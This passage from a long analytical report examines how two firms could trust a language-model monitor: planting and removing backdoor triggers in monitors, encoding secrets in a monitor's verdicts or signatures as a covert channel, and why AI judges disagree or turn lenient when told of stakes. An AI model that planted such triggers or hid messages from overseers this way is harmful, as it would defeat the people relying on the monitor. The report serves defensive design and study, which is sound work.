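If B inspects a monitor that A supplied and finds nothing, either the monitor is clean or B's methods missed the trigger. Most tools for removing triggers are of little use at this point. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, edits a language model's weights so that it ignores a trigger, but assumes that the defender already knows what the trigger is. Even a known trigger is hard to remove reliably. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on trojaned models in 2020. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe removing a known trigger without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem, and warn that defenders can't be certain the model is clean afterwards.

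B can still change the monitor, or what the monitor reads, in ways that would probably disable a trigger if there is one.

### Averaging the monitor with another model

*BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning 1 percent of a grading model's training data raised the average grade of its supplier's answers to about 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 5, two to three times the previous average.

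Tong and colleagues then looked for a defence that works without finding the trigger. In their most severe attack, with 10 percent of the data poisoned, the judge gave the supplier's answers 4.9 on average and the top grade 93.8 percent of the time. They merged this judge, by averaging the weights, with a second one they had trained from the same base model to pick the better of two answers. The merged judge gave the supplier's answers 1.62 on average, close to the 1.51 they had earned before the poisoning, and never gave them the top grade.

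The test used only 80 answers, so a trigger that still worked up to about 4 percent of the time could have gone unnoticed. Merging apparently didn't make the judge worse at grading. On clean answers, its grades matched those of GPT-4o-mini 54 percent of the time, up from 45 percent before merging.

Merging helped much less when the judge had to choose between two answers. The judge preferred the supplier's answer 22.5 percent of the time before it was poisoned, 95 percent after, and 58.8 percent once merged. Tong and colleagues attribute the defence to averaging, which dilutes the changes that make the trigger work. That explanation makes most sense when the other model is clean, but both of theirs were poisoned, so it is unclear why merging worked so well for grading. A and B's monitor gives a score, so it is more like the grading judge, though it reads much longer and messier material.

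A supplier who expects the averaging could also prepare for it. If the trigger needs a certain weight to rise by 0.1, the supplier could raise it by 0.2, so that enough remains after averaging. The larger change might make the trigger easier to find. Averaging can't remove a trigger that was already in the base model, since both models would have inherited it.

### Removing a trigger without detecting it

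Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some simple kinds of classifier, a defender can remove a trigger without learning whether there was one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from a way of correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds or subtracts two numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. Someone who wants 17 + 25 picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 if counting down past zero continues from 99. The program then adds 77 and 65 to get 42. It is never given 17 + 25, so it doesn't matter whether the supplier corrupted that sum. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³).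 Repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes a mistake unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to three types of classifier or predictor. The first type is close to a linear function. For each input, the defender draws a line through it, queries the model at two random points on that line, and calculates the prediction from the two outputs. The defender repeats this and takes the median. This requires no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features. The second type is close to a polynomial, and the defender needs to query more points on each line.

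The third type takes yes-or-no inputs and depends on a limited number of strong patterns. It includes shallow decision trees and functions that use only a few of their inputs. The defender queries the supplied model to find which patterns matter, then builds a new model by measuring the strength of each pattern from fresh labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list of patterns, so the supplier can't use the list to carry a hidden trigger into the new model.

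The defender only has to query the supplied model and doesn't need its weights. It must check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. It must also know how the inputs are distributed, and these proofs assume they are spread evenly over all possibilities. The correct answers must have the simple form, and the supplier must have no control over them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that without some assumption about the data, removing a trigger can take as much work as training a new classifier.

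A language model that judges transcripts meets few of these conditions. Bargaining records are not spread evenly over all possible texts, and A and B write many of them. A sum can be worked out by combining the answers to random other sums, but nobody knows how to use answers about random other bargains to work out whether A used B's figures in this one. For decision trees up to ten questions deep, the theorem also requires the supplied model to be wrong on fewer than about 3 inputs in 100 million, whereas A and B's monitor misses one breach in ten. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary, and ask whether the same approach could work for broader kinds of real-world data, or whether access to the weights would help.

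### Retraining, rewriting and a second monitor

A and B therefore have to rely on measures without such a guarantee. The side that receives the monitor can train it further on its own clean examples to try to overwrite the trigger. When Tong and colleagues did this to the grading judge, it gave the top grade 6.25 percent of the time instead of 93.8 percent. But its agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 45 to 35 percent, a difference of only eight answers, which may be partly chance. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead, which leaves the weights unchanged, reduced the rate of top grades only to 75 percent.

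Retraining should work best on triggers that came in through poisoned data. But Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that a supplier can protect a trigger against retraining. The supplier adds a layer to the network that leaves its answers unchanged but prevents gradient descent, the usual training method, from changing any of its weights. If A had done this, B would probably notice that training had no effect and could reject the monitor. Retraining would also require labelled transcripts that B trusts and A's consent to changing the monitor.

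A program could also reword the records before the monitor reads them. B's phrase "subject to the usual tolerance on flange depth" might become "within the normal limits for the flange", and a trigger that depends on the exact words would stop working. Blocking known phrases is weaker because, as Kaneko points out, a trigger rule can accept an unlimited number of phrases. But rewording can destroy evidence. If A's note reads "43, because aluminium fell this week" and the program shortens it to "offer 43", an honest offer looks suspicious. Tong and colleagues ruled out rewriting for their judges because it might unfairly alter answers that contained no trigger. They also tried a filter for out-of-place words, which flagged 94 percent of the texts with a rare-word trigger but also 82.5 percent of those without one.

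Both sides would have to agree to the rewording program, because it determines what the monitor sees. They should choose it after the supplier hands over the monitor, or the supplier could train a trigger that survives the rewording. Goldwasser and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022 with adding random noise to a classifier's inputs. The noise works against triggers that change the input by less than the noise does, so a supplier who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that makes a bigger change. A trigger based on meaning, such as a mention of a trade fair in a bargain that ends in the last week of a quarter, would probably survive any fair rewording.

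A and B can also fix the monitor's weights before the monitored period begins, by exchanging its hash before B discloses its costs. This prevents the supplier from adding a trigger later to fit existing records, but it doesn't remove triggers already in the monitor. For example, if B could update its monitor in June, it could build a trigger from a phrase in messages it sent in March. With the weights fixed, B has to choose the trigger first and then send it to A, which keeps the message. Exchanging hashes takes almost no effort, but both sides have to agree not to change the file until the period ends, even if an honest supplier finds a fault in it.

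Finally, they could add a second monitor from a different maker, trained on different data. A trigger in one would probably have no effect on the other. This roughly doubles the computation and will produce some disagreements in honest cases. A has to consent because another program will read its secrets, and B has to agree to what happens when the verdicts differ. Monitors from different makers can still share weaknesses, however. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a false shortcut from ordinary data, such as always associating cows with grass. Two monitors could independently learn that notes mentioning a legal review usually come from honest buyers, and A could exploit this without planting anything.

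### Who may change the monitor

A party that is allowed to retrain a monitor to remove a trigger could also use the retraining to plant one. If A supplies the monitor and lets B retrain it privately as a precaution, B could make its phrase about flange depth a trigger and return a file that A understands no better than B understood the original. B would then be in the supplier's position, and if A insisted on retraining the monitor again, B would once more have to trust a monitor that A had last modified.

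Neither side can change the monitor alone. As with joint training, the two sides could supervise a single run in a trusted execution environment, or they could write down a procedure, each carry it out, and compare the results.

In both cases they also have to guard against tampering with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2022: the side that checks the training can supply the numbers, the side that does the training can prove it drew them fairly, or several parties can generate them together. The last suits A and B best, because each would suspect numbers the other had chosen. Each picks a long random number and sends the other its hash. Once both hashes have arrived, A and B reveal their numbers and add them. Neither can steer the total, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. They also need a penalty for refusing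 to reveal a number, because the side that reveals second could otherwise keep forcing restarts until it liked the total.

Averaging two models is easier to supervise because it needs no random numbers or training data, and both sides can repeat it within minutes. But if B saw A's file first, it could choose its own weights to produce exactly the average it wanted. For a weight that is 0.10 in A's file, B could get an average of 0.25 by submitting 0.40. Each side should therefore send the hash of its finished file before it sees the other's file.

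### What A and B could do, and what risk remains

A and B could combine several of these measures:

1. Each side trains its own monitor from the same public model and sends the other its hash.
2. They exchange the files, average them, and check that they get the same result.
3. They run the acceptance test on the merged monitor, because averaging may have changed its accuracy.
4. They record its hash before B discloses its costs.
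5. After each bargain, a monitor built on a different public model reads the same records.

This gives both sides a reason to accept the changes, since averaging weakens a trigger from either of them. But they can't measure how well it has worked. Tong and colleagues knew the trigger and could count how often it still succeeded, whereas A and B don't know whether there is one. They could estimate the effect by planting their own triggers in spare copies and checking whether these survive the averaging, though this would be informative only if hidden triggers respond as the planted ones do. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies a related question by giving models eight backdoors, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the others. All eight respond to sequences of three random words, so they would be a poor guide to a trigger based on meaning.

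The remaining risk depends on how often a trigger still works after averaging. Suppose A planted one and writes it into its notes whenever it breaks the promise. If averaging disables the trigger completely, the merged monitor still catches 90 percent of breaches. If the trigger works half the time, the monitor catches 45 percent. The second monitor might catch many of the breaches the first one misses, unless A has also found a weakness in that one.

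B would gain less from a trigger that works half the time. B would have to send A the phrase about twice to cause each false accusation, which would give A more messages to compare.

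## What a monitor's verdicts can leak

A's secrets can leak even through a monitor without a hidden trigger. The monitor reads A's budget, notes and terms with C, and B sees its verdicts. B could learn A's secrets by putting well-chosen questions to an honest monitor, or by supplying a dishonest one whose verdicts encode them.

### Honest answers to chosen questions

Suppose B may ask the monitor any yes-or-no question about A's records and wants to know A's reserve price, the most A would pay for a housing. B assumes the price is between 20.00 and 71.15 euros in steps of 5 cents, which gives 1,024 possible prices. B first asks whether the price is at least 45.60, which splits the list in half. If the answer is yes, B asks about 58.40, the middle of the upper half, and if that answer is no, B asks about 52.00. Each answer halves the number of prices left, so after ten truthful answers B knows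 the exact price.

Banning questions about the budget wouldn't help much, because B could instead ask whether A's agent would have turned down an offer of 52 euros. A limit on the number of questions helps more, but it has to be low. Rowstron's example limit of 40 questions would be enough to learn four numbers of this kind.

The plan that A and B signed allows only one question, but B still chooses part of the input because it writes the disclosure. The plan marks every number in A's offers that is close to one of B's figures, so the monitor will probably report a breach more often when A's numbers are close to B's. B could disclose a false cost of 43 euros in one bargain and 47 in the next, and see which one leads to an accusation. This would give B a rough idea of what A offers C. But each attempt would take a whole bargain, and the false figure would spoil the joint design that the disclosure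 was for.

### Verdicts used as a code

A dishonest monitor can pass information to B by giving wrong verdicts. If B has trained the monitor to report a breach whenever A's notes show a budget above 50 euros, a false accusation suggests to B that it can hold out for a higher price. On an order of 10,000 housings, getting 49 euros each instead of 46 would bring B another 30,000 euros. B would still have the information even if A later disproved the accusation and recovered its deposit.

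A one-bit verdict carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if both verdicts are equally likely. A would stop using a monitor that accused it half the time. Suppose A tolerates accusations in 1 percent of bargains. B then expects the verdict "compliant" anyway and usually learns little when it arrives. The average amount of information per verdict is at most

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)),

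where p is the share of verdicts that report a breach. For p = 0.01, this is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.081 bits. A thousand verdicts can therefore carry about 81 bits.

A simple code gets fairly close to this limit. B divides the 1,000 verdicts into ten blocks of 100 and has the monitor report one breach in each block. The breach can come at any of 100 positions, so each block carries 6.6 bits and all ten carry 66 bits.

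The monitor can do this without remembering earlier verdicts. If A's notes always include its reserve price and the records are numbered, the monitor can use the number to determine which part of the price to send and whether this record is the right place to report a breach. Clearing the monitor's memory after every use, as Shumailov and colleagues require, would not prevent this.

Eighty-one bits is only about ten characters of ordinary computer text, too few to hold a contract, but the secrets that matter in bargaining are often short. A's reserve price takes 10 bits, as in the example above. The day of the year by which A must have the housings takes 9, its maximum order on a scale of 1,024 steps takes 10, and its favourite among 16 rival suppliers takes 4, so together they take 33 bits.

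How quickly B could learn them depends on how often the monitor gives a verdict and how many accusations A will put up with:

| Share of verdicts reporting a breach | Most bits per verdict | In 1,000 verdicts | In a year of weekly verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 1,000 | 52 |
| 5 percent | 0.29 | 286 | 15 |
| 1 percent | 0.081 | 81 | 4 |

With one verdict a week and an accusation rate of 1 percent, 1,000 verdicts would take about 19 years, and most of A's secrets would be out of date long before then. In a data centre that carried out 300 audits a day, they would take less than four days. The middle row is closest to A and B's monitor, which has a false alarm rate of 5 percent. A expects false accusations at that rate even from an honest monitor, so one designed to leak secrets could encode them in which bargains it accuses without raising the total, and a less accurate monitor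 could leak more this way.

### The missile shell game

The United States faced the same problem in arms control when it looked for a way to let the Soviet Union count its missiles without finding them. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, describes the Carter administration's plan. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, and observers could not tell whether a truck was carrying one. The Soviet Union would then have to destroy all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting the missiles. Each silo would also contain a Soviet sensor to prove that there were no more than 100 missiles in total. The sensor would detect whether a missile was present, sign this one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

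The signature was there to stop the United States from forging answers. But ten bits are enough to distinguish 1,024 silos, so if the sensor could secretly send ten more bits, it could include the silo's number, and Moscow would know where the missiles were.

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that the part of a message that proves its origin can hide such bits. He called this a subliminal channel. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) explained it using a system where the host must be able to read every message but not forge one. The sender adds an agreed ending to the message, such as 16 zeros, and encrypts the result with a secret key. The host has a different key that only decrypts, so it can check that the message contains nothing unexpected before passing it on, but it can't encrypt a message of its own.

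In the dishonest version, the sender secretly has two encryption keys. The host's key correctly decrypts ciphertexts made with either one, so the host sees the message it expected. The receiver, who knows both encryption keys, encrypts the decrypted message with each and checks which result matches the ciphertext that arrived. The hidden bit is 0 if the sender used the first key and 1 if it used the second.

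The hidden bit makes forgery easier. In Simmons's example, the message has 48 bits and the zeros add 16, so an encrypted message has 64. If each message has one valid encryption, a forger who sends 64 random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of hitting a valid one. If each message has two, the chance doubles to 1 in 32,768. Each further hidden bit doubles it again, so with ten it is 1 in 64. A system can use some of its authentication bits to carry hidden information, but it loses one bit of protection against forgery for each bit it hides. The Soviet Union would have had to weigh the risk of American forgeries against the value of the silo numbers.

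Some digital signatures don't require this trade. In the two schemes Simmons examined, a signed message is three times as long as the message alone. One third is the message, one third's worth of bits provides the authentication, and the rest serves neither purpose, so it can carry a hidden message. In one of the schemes, Taher Elgamal's, the signer chooses a new random number for each signature. A dishonest signer uses the hidden message instead, and a receiver who has the signer's secret key can work it out from the signature. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, said the most popular schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits, up from a couple of bits at the start.

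*Nuclear Command and Control* gives a cruder method for the widely used Digital Signature Algorithm. The signer tries random numbers until ten agreed positions in the signature contain the ten bits it wants to send, which would take about a thousand attempts on average. To prevent this, the paper suggests a signature scheme without a random number, such as RSA, in which each message has only one possible signature.

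A and B plan to release a single word, but B will want a signature that proves the word came from the agreed program. If a program supplied by B could choose the random number in that signature, it could send A's reserve price with the first verdict, even if that verdict was correct. A and B therefore have to count the signature as part of the output.

Some of the history is uncertain, but that doesn't affect the mathematics. The missile story rests mainly on Simmons's account, which he published about 20 years after the events, and he may have confused the Minuteman missile with the newer MX. In an earlier account, from 1985, he traced the problem to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. It is also unclear how the Soviet sensor would have hidden the extra bits. The United States never used the shell game.

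### Schemes that remove the hidden channel

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) proposed a way to authenticate messages that leaves almost no room for hidden ones. The host country acts as an active "warden", who changes the numbers that pass between sender and receiver instead of only reading them.

The sender gives the message to the warden, who forwards it. The sender then has to convince the receiver that the message is authentic, which takes several rounds of the following exchange:

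1. The sender chooses a secret number, calculates a second number from it and gives that to the warden. The warden multiplies it by a number of his own, calculated in the same way from a truly random one, and forwards the product.
2. The receiver sends a random string of zeros and ones as a question.
3. The sender calculates an answer that depends on the question, the message, its secret number and its secret key. The warden checks the answer, multiplies it by his own random number and forwards the result.
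4. The receiver checks that the answer fits the question and the product from the first step.

The warden's two changes match, so an honest answer still passes the check. But the warden mixes his own random numbers into everything the receiver sees, which destroys any pattern hidden in the sender's. The receiver needs very little trust in the warden, who can't produce valid answers himself. The warden can also add random bits to the receiver's questions, in case the receiver tries to use them to send instructions back to the sender. A and B could use this arrangement with B's monitor as the sender, A as the warden and B as the receiver.

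The sender can still leak one bit by giving a wrong answer on purpose, which forces the warden to stop the exchange, and the receiver will notice. Desmedt did not count this as a subliminal channel because the warden notices it too and can arrest the sender. The receiver also can't be sure what the interruption means, since the warden could have caused it by trying to pass off a fake message.

When a monitor gives many verdicts, one deliberate failure can leak more than one bit, because B also learns when it happened. Suppose A and B agree to tolerate one failure in 1,000 verdicts. The failure can come at any of 1,000 points or not at all, which makes 1,001 possibilities, or almost ten bits, about enough to encode A's reserve price. A would see the failure but might not be able to tell it from an ordinary hardware fault. Cankaya's count of one bit per fault would be too low for a long series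 of audits, unless B can't tell which audit failed.

Desmedt's scheme covers only the digital content of the messages. He warned that a sender could also hide information in small variations of the signal or its timing, and cited earlier work by Simmons for a remedy.

### What it costs to limit the output

The easiest limit to adopt is the one already in A and B's plan, which allows a fixed question and one verdict for each bargain. However, it keeps B from following up on a suspicious offer. The limit protects A better if A also removes secrets unrelated to the promise, such as its terms with other suppliers, before the monitor reads the records. B has to agree on what A may remove, because A could otherwise remove the evidence of a breach.

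When the verdict arrives should not depend on the records. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, so a longer answer takes longer, and anyone who measures the time learns something about the answer. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) have their model always produce the same number of tokens, padding short answers with extra tokens that the program later removes. Every answer therefore takes as long as the longest one. A and B could more simply release each verdict at noon on the tenth day after a bargain, since neither needs it within seconds.

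An outsider who controls the computer may also see which files the program opens. Duddu and He tested this with a database of private documents. When the program opened only the documents that best matched a question, an observer could pick out a relevant one 63 percent of the time. When the program read every document in the same order for every question, that fell to 5 percent. With a single party asking, this increased the running time by 41 to 132 percent, depending on the model. A and B's monitor already reads all the records for a bargain, so the added running time would probably be small.

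The two sides could also have the monitor give one combined verdict for each batch of 50 bargains, so that 1,000 bargains produce only 20 verdicts and can leak at most 20 bits. But B would then learn of a breach later and wouldn't know which bargain it was in. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the monitor would also wrongly flag at least one bargain in 92 percent of honest batches (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the combined verdict reports a breach only when seven or more bargains are flagged, A is wrongly accused in about 1 percent of batches. But A could then break its promise twice in every batch, and the combined verdict usually wouldn't report a breach.

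Adding noise has a similar drawback. Suppose the program reverses each verdict with 10 percent probability, using random numbers that A and B generate together. Each verdict can then carry at most 0.53 bits about what the monitor decided, but the detection rate falls from 90 to 82 percent and the false alarm rate rises from 5 to 14 percent. B could also have the monitor repeat its signal over several bargains and average out the noise, as long as A's reserve price stayed the same. The reduction in leakage therefore doesn't seem to justify the extra errors when a promise is backed by a deposit.

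It may be better to run five monitors from different suppliers and release only the majority's verdict. A single dishonest monitor could then signal only when the other four were split two against two, and it would take three working together to control every verdict. This takes five times the computation, and A has to let five programs read its records, although none of them can send anything out alone. How often the majority is wrong depends on whether the monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

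### Why A can't find every leak by rerunning the monitor

If A has a copy of the agreed monitor, it can run the copy on the same records and compare the verdicts. A difference would show that someone changed the verdict or that the machine ran a different program. A can make this comparison before B receives the verdict if the verdict passes through a device that A controls, as in the Glass Perimeter.

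The comparison works only if the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same records. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a borderline case might produce "breach" in three runs out of ten and "compliant" in the rest. Someone who controlled the random numbers could repeat the run until it gave the verdict they wanted to send, as a signer can with the random numbers in a signature. A would see nothing wrong, because its own copy sometimes gives that verdict too. A and B can prevent this by having the model always choose its most likely next word. Duddu and He do this for the model that checks their system's answers.

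But rerunning the monitor can't expose a leak that B trained into it, just as it can't expose a hidden trigger, because A's copy gives the same false verdict.

*Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021) studies classifiers that leak in this way. A user runs a server's classifier on her private data and shows the server only the output. The classifier counts as honest if it is accurate enough at its official task, such as estimating one attribute of the data, and as curious if the server can also infer a second, sensitive attribute from the output accurately enough. A classifier can be both on the same data, so high accuracy on the official task doesn't rule out a leak.

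The outputs in that work were probabilities for each category, which can hide much more information than a single bit. If B saw the monitor's score from 0 to 100, each verdict could carry up to 6.7 bits, and A would see nothing suspicious in a score of 13 instead of 12. If the monitor releases only one word, a monitor trained to leak information has to change some verdicts, which causes errors that A might notice.

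A can look for leaks by changing one secret at a time. For example, it can take the records of 200 honest bargains, replace a budget of 48 euros with 52 throughout, and run the monitor on both versions. If several verdicts change from "compliant" to "breach", A has good reason to suspect a leak. Some changes may be innocent, because a budget can help explain why an agent opened at 43. A also has to guess which secret to change, and B could make the leak depend on a second condition, such as a phrase in its own messages. The test is still more useful than rerunning the monitor on unchanged records, and it requires only computing time.

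### The Trusted Model Environment

Duddu and He built a system that lets several parties ask a language model about private data, and measured how much it leaked. Their experiment is the most detailed so far on the kind of arrangement A and B would use, although their model answers in sentences instead of a single word. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, so the main remaining danger is that someone could get it to reveal the data by asking the right question.

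Duddu and He disturbed the model's internal activity in the way most likely to bring out sensitive details, and trained it to withhold them anyway. Another model reads each answer before release. If it finds a leak, the system rewrites the answer to remove only the sensitive part.

The experiments used three language models of 7 to 9 billion weights on three tasks: answering questions about one party's document, finding which categories of item several parties' private lists have in common, and answering questions from a private database. The sensitive details were names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that a standard detection program had found in public texts. Some questions were ordinary, some were adversarial questions generated by a known method for manipulating language models, and some asked for the details indirectly, for example by having the model describe a name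 or spell it out.

They counted an answer as a verbatim leak if it contained a sensitive detail word for word, and as a semantic leak if it revealed one in any form, including a paraphrase. These were the results for questions about a document, as the share of answers that leaked before any controls, after the training alone, and after both controls:

| Model | Type of question | Verbatim leaks | Semantic leaks |
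|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | Adversarial | 100%, 18%, 1% | 100%, 20%, 3% |
| Ministral-8B | Indirect | 54%, 18%, 1% | 64%, 21%, 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | Adversarial | 100%, 11%, 1% | 100%, 12%, 1% |
| gemma-2-9b | Indirect | 22%, 33%, 5% | 49%, 34%, 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Adversarial | 57%, 16%, 1% | 59%, 21%, 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Indirect | 63%, 14%, 1% | 66%, 19%, 3% |

Results on the other two tasks were similar, with at most 5 percent of answers leaking after both controls. The training alone was less reliable. With gemma-2-9b and the private database, it raised verbatim leaks in reply to indirect questions from 61 to 89 percent, and adding the second control cut them to 5 percent. Duddu and He also report that questions designed to get past both controls did not work well against the trained models.

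The controls made the models slightly less useful. Duddu and He scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched the correct ones. Scores fell by 0.01 to 0.02 for questions about a document and by 0.02 to 0.03 for the database. In finding shared categories, two models did about as well as before, but gemma-2-9b's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. On unrelated questions about general knowledge and common sense, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between the five runs of each experiment, so the exact losses are uncertain.

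The second control also takes time. Checking an answer added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it added another 29.4. An answer about a document therefore took about 11 seconds if the checker found nothing and about 40 if it found a leak. Unless the system made every answer take the same time, the person asking could tell from a long wait that the question had touched on something sensitive.

A leak rate of 3 percent is low only if B asks few questions. If each attempt succeeded independently with that probability, B would get at least one leak in 100 attempts about 95 percent of the time, and a single leaked sentence could contain A's whole reserve price. If the monitor released only one bit per attempt, B could learn at most 100 bits from 100 attempts, and A and B's plan allows only one attempt per bargain. A one-word output is therefore enough to judge a promise and protects A better than these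 controls do. The controls would be more useful if A and B wanted the monitor to explain its verdicts.

Duddu and He describe their leak rates as a lower bound because they counted only the details that the detection program found. The program was not set up to detect prices, so their tests would not have counted a reserve price of 52 euros as a leak. A would have to mark such figures as sensitive itself. The experiments also started from ordinary public models and assumed that the attacker was one of the people asking questions, so they don't show how well the controls would work against a model that B had trained to leak.

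## Why two classifiers disagree and how their verdicts can be combined

A and B could use a second monitor to catch breaches that a hidden trigger conceals from the first, or a panel of five to limit leaks. Either way, they need a rule for combining the verdicts, because even honestly built monitors sometimes disagree about the same records.

### One transcript, two verdicts

Suppose C last quoted 45 euros per housing and told A that 20 of those euros were for aluminium. A's records then contain the following:

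| Time | Entry in A's records |
|---|---|
| 3 March | B discloses its unit cost of 41.20 euros, including 17.60 for aluminium. |
| 9 June, 10:02 | A's agent opens a public price index, which shows that aluminium has fallen 10 percent since C's quote. |
| 9 June, 10:05 | The agent notes that C saves 2 euros on aluminium, and that 45 less 2 is 43. |
| 9 June, 10:09 | The agent opens B's disclosure. |
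| 9 June, 10:10 | The agent notes that 43 looks reasonable. |
| 9 June, 10:12 | The agent offers C 43 euros. |

Under the signed plan, the classifiers must judge whether the agent relied on B's figures in deciding what to offer, a question with two reasonable readings. One classifier returns "compliant", because the agent had worked out 43 from permitted sources before it opened the disclosure, and the number didn't change afterwards. Another returns "breach", because the agent checked its number against B's cost before sending the offer, and might have gone lower if B's cost had been 36 euros.

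### Why honest monitors disagree

The cause here is a vague promise, which leaves unclear whether checking a number counts as relying on it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) found a similar split on a large scale. In 10,276 cases where a language model had changed its answer to match a planted hint, two classifiers checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. One searched for set phrases and passed the remaining cases to three language models. The other was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The hint was an opinion, such as a professor's suggestion, in 2,034 of the cases. The first classifier alone found an acknowledgement in 883 of these, and Claude alone found one in 2. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 if two classifiers agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree.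 It was 0.06 for these cases. The study had no correct labels, so it can't show which classifier was better.

A longer rulebook doesn't necessarily make classifiers agree more. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025) gave three leading models the full rules OpenAI publishes for its own models and asked them whether various answers complied. Any two of the models agreed only about 70 percent of the time, largely because they interpreted the rules differently. Many of the test cases were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary cases would probably be higher.

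Better drafting can reduce this kind of disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods borrowed from law, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the models how to interpret them. Across 5,000 scenarios, both methods made a panel of models significantly more consistent. If A and B added a rule that opening the disclosure while preparing an offer to C counts as a breach, both classifiers would flag the June transcript. But that rule would also penalise an agent that opened the file by mistake and miss one that remembered the figures from March.

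Classifiers also learn different things from their training examples. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) ran three safety classifiers on the same answers to harmful questions. Llama Guard flagged 14 percent of the answers, ShieldGemma 17 percent and WildGuard 20 percent, but the rates differed much more on some topics. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2 percent of the answers to questions about fraud, while the others flagged about 15 percent. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged 33 percent, far more than either of the others. Kappa for the three pairs was between 0.47 and 0.66. Four other classifiers of harmful text agreed less in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026), where most pairs scored below 0.20. If A and B's monitor were trained mainly on transcripts about prices, it might overlook an agent that used B's figures to press C on delivery times.

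Different thresholds are a simpler cause of disagreement. If two monitors both give the June transcript a score of 75, the one with a threshold of 70 reports a breach and the one with a threshold of 80 doesn't. Models can also be stricter or more lenient without an explicit threshold. In *SpecEval* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was consistently more lenient than the other judges applying the same rules, and GPT-4.1 was the strictest.

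If only the thresholds differed, the stricter monitor would flag everything the more lenient one did. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compares three commercial services that tell advertisers which news articles to avoid. They disagreed on 42 percent of the articles. IAS flagged the most and Oracle the fewest, but Oracle flagged 21 articles that IAS passed. A and B could check whether each monitor flags things in their test bargains that the other passes. If so, adjusting a threshold won't remove the disagreements.

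Finally, the monitors may see different context. One that reads A's talks with C from May might know why the agent chose 43, while one that starts in June doesn't. Irrelevant context can also change verdicts. In one test in *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping labels that dated one text to 2025 and another to 1950 changed 16 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts on which text was better. A and B can avoid differences in context by having one preparation program give every monitor the same records.

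### Telling the monitor what is at stake

Information about a verdict's consequences can also change the verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Over Content* by having three language models judge whether each of 1,520 responses was safe. The responses came from two safety benchmarks and one general benchmark, and included safe answers, refusals, and subtly or openly harmful answers.

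Each model judged every response under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral. The other three each added a sentence saying that the model that had supposedly written the responses would be retrained if it scored low, permanently removed if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high. This produced 18,240 judgments (1,520 × 3 × 4). Only the added sentence could explain a consistent difference between the sets.

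All three judges became more lenient on average. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of responses judged unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the consequence. Averaging their detailed results over the two safety benchmarks suggests a smaller fall of about 1.6 points. The largest fall on those benchmarks was for subtly harmful responses. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion weights flagged 23.3 percent of them, down from 33.1 percent, when its instructions said that high scores would lead to a wide release. Gupta and colleagues had expected this instruction to make judges stricter.

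A keyword search of that model's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. A and B therefore couldn't rely on a monitor's explanation to reveal this influence. The experiment didn't test the most advanced commercial models or specialised safety classifiers, so the effect may be smaller or larger for their monitor.

The safest course is to keep the deposit out of the monitor's instructions and have the preparation program remove references to it from the records. Otherwise A could try to influence the monitor by noting that losing the deposit would force it to close a factory. B could try to influence the monitor the other way by writing to A that its auditors have confirmed a breach. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that, on four of five datasets, claims that an agent had failed overturned correct verdicts more often than claims that it had succeeded.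 Claims attributed to an expert had the most effect. A claim in the middle of the record had about half as much effect as one in the instructions, which gives A a little protection.

### When models make the same mistake

When two monitors disagree, A and B at least learn that the case is uncertain. If both monitors make the same mistake, their verdicts match and neither side has a reason to look further.

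How much a panel adds depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

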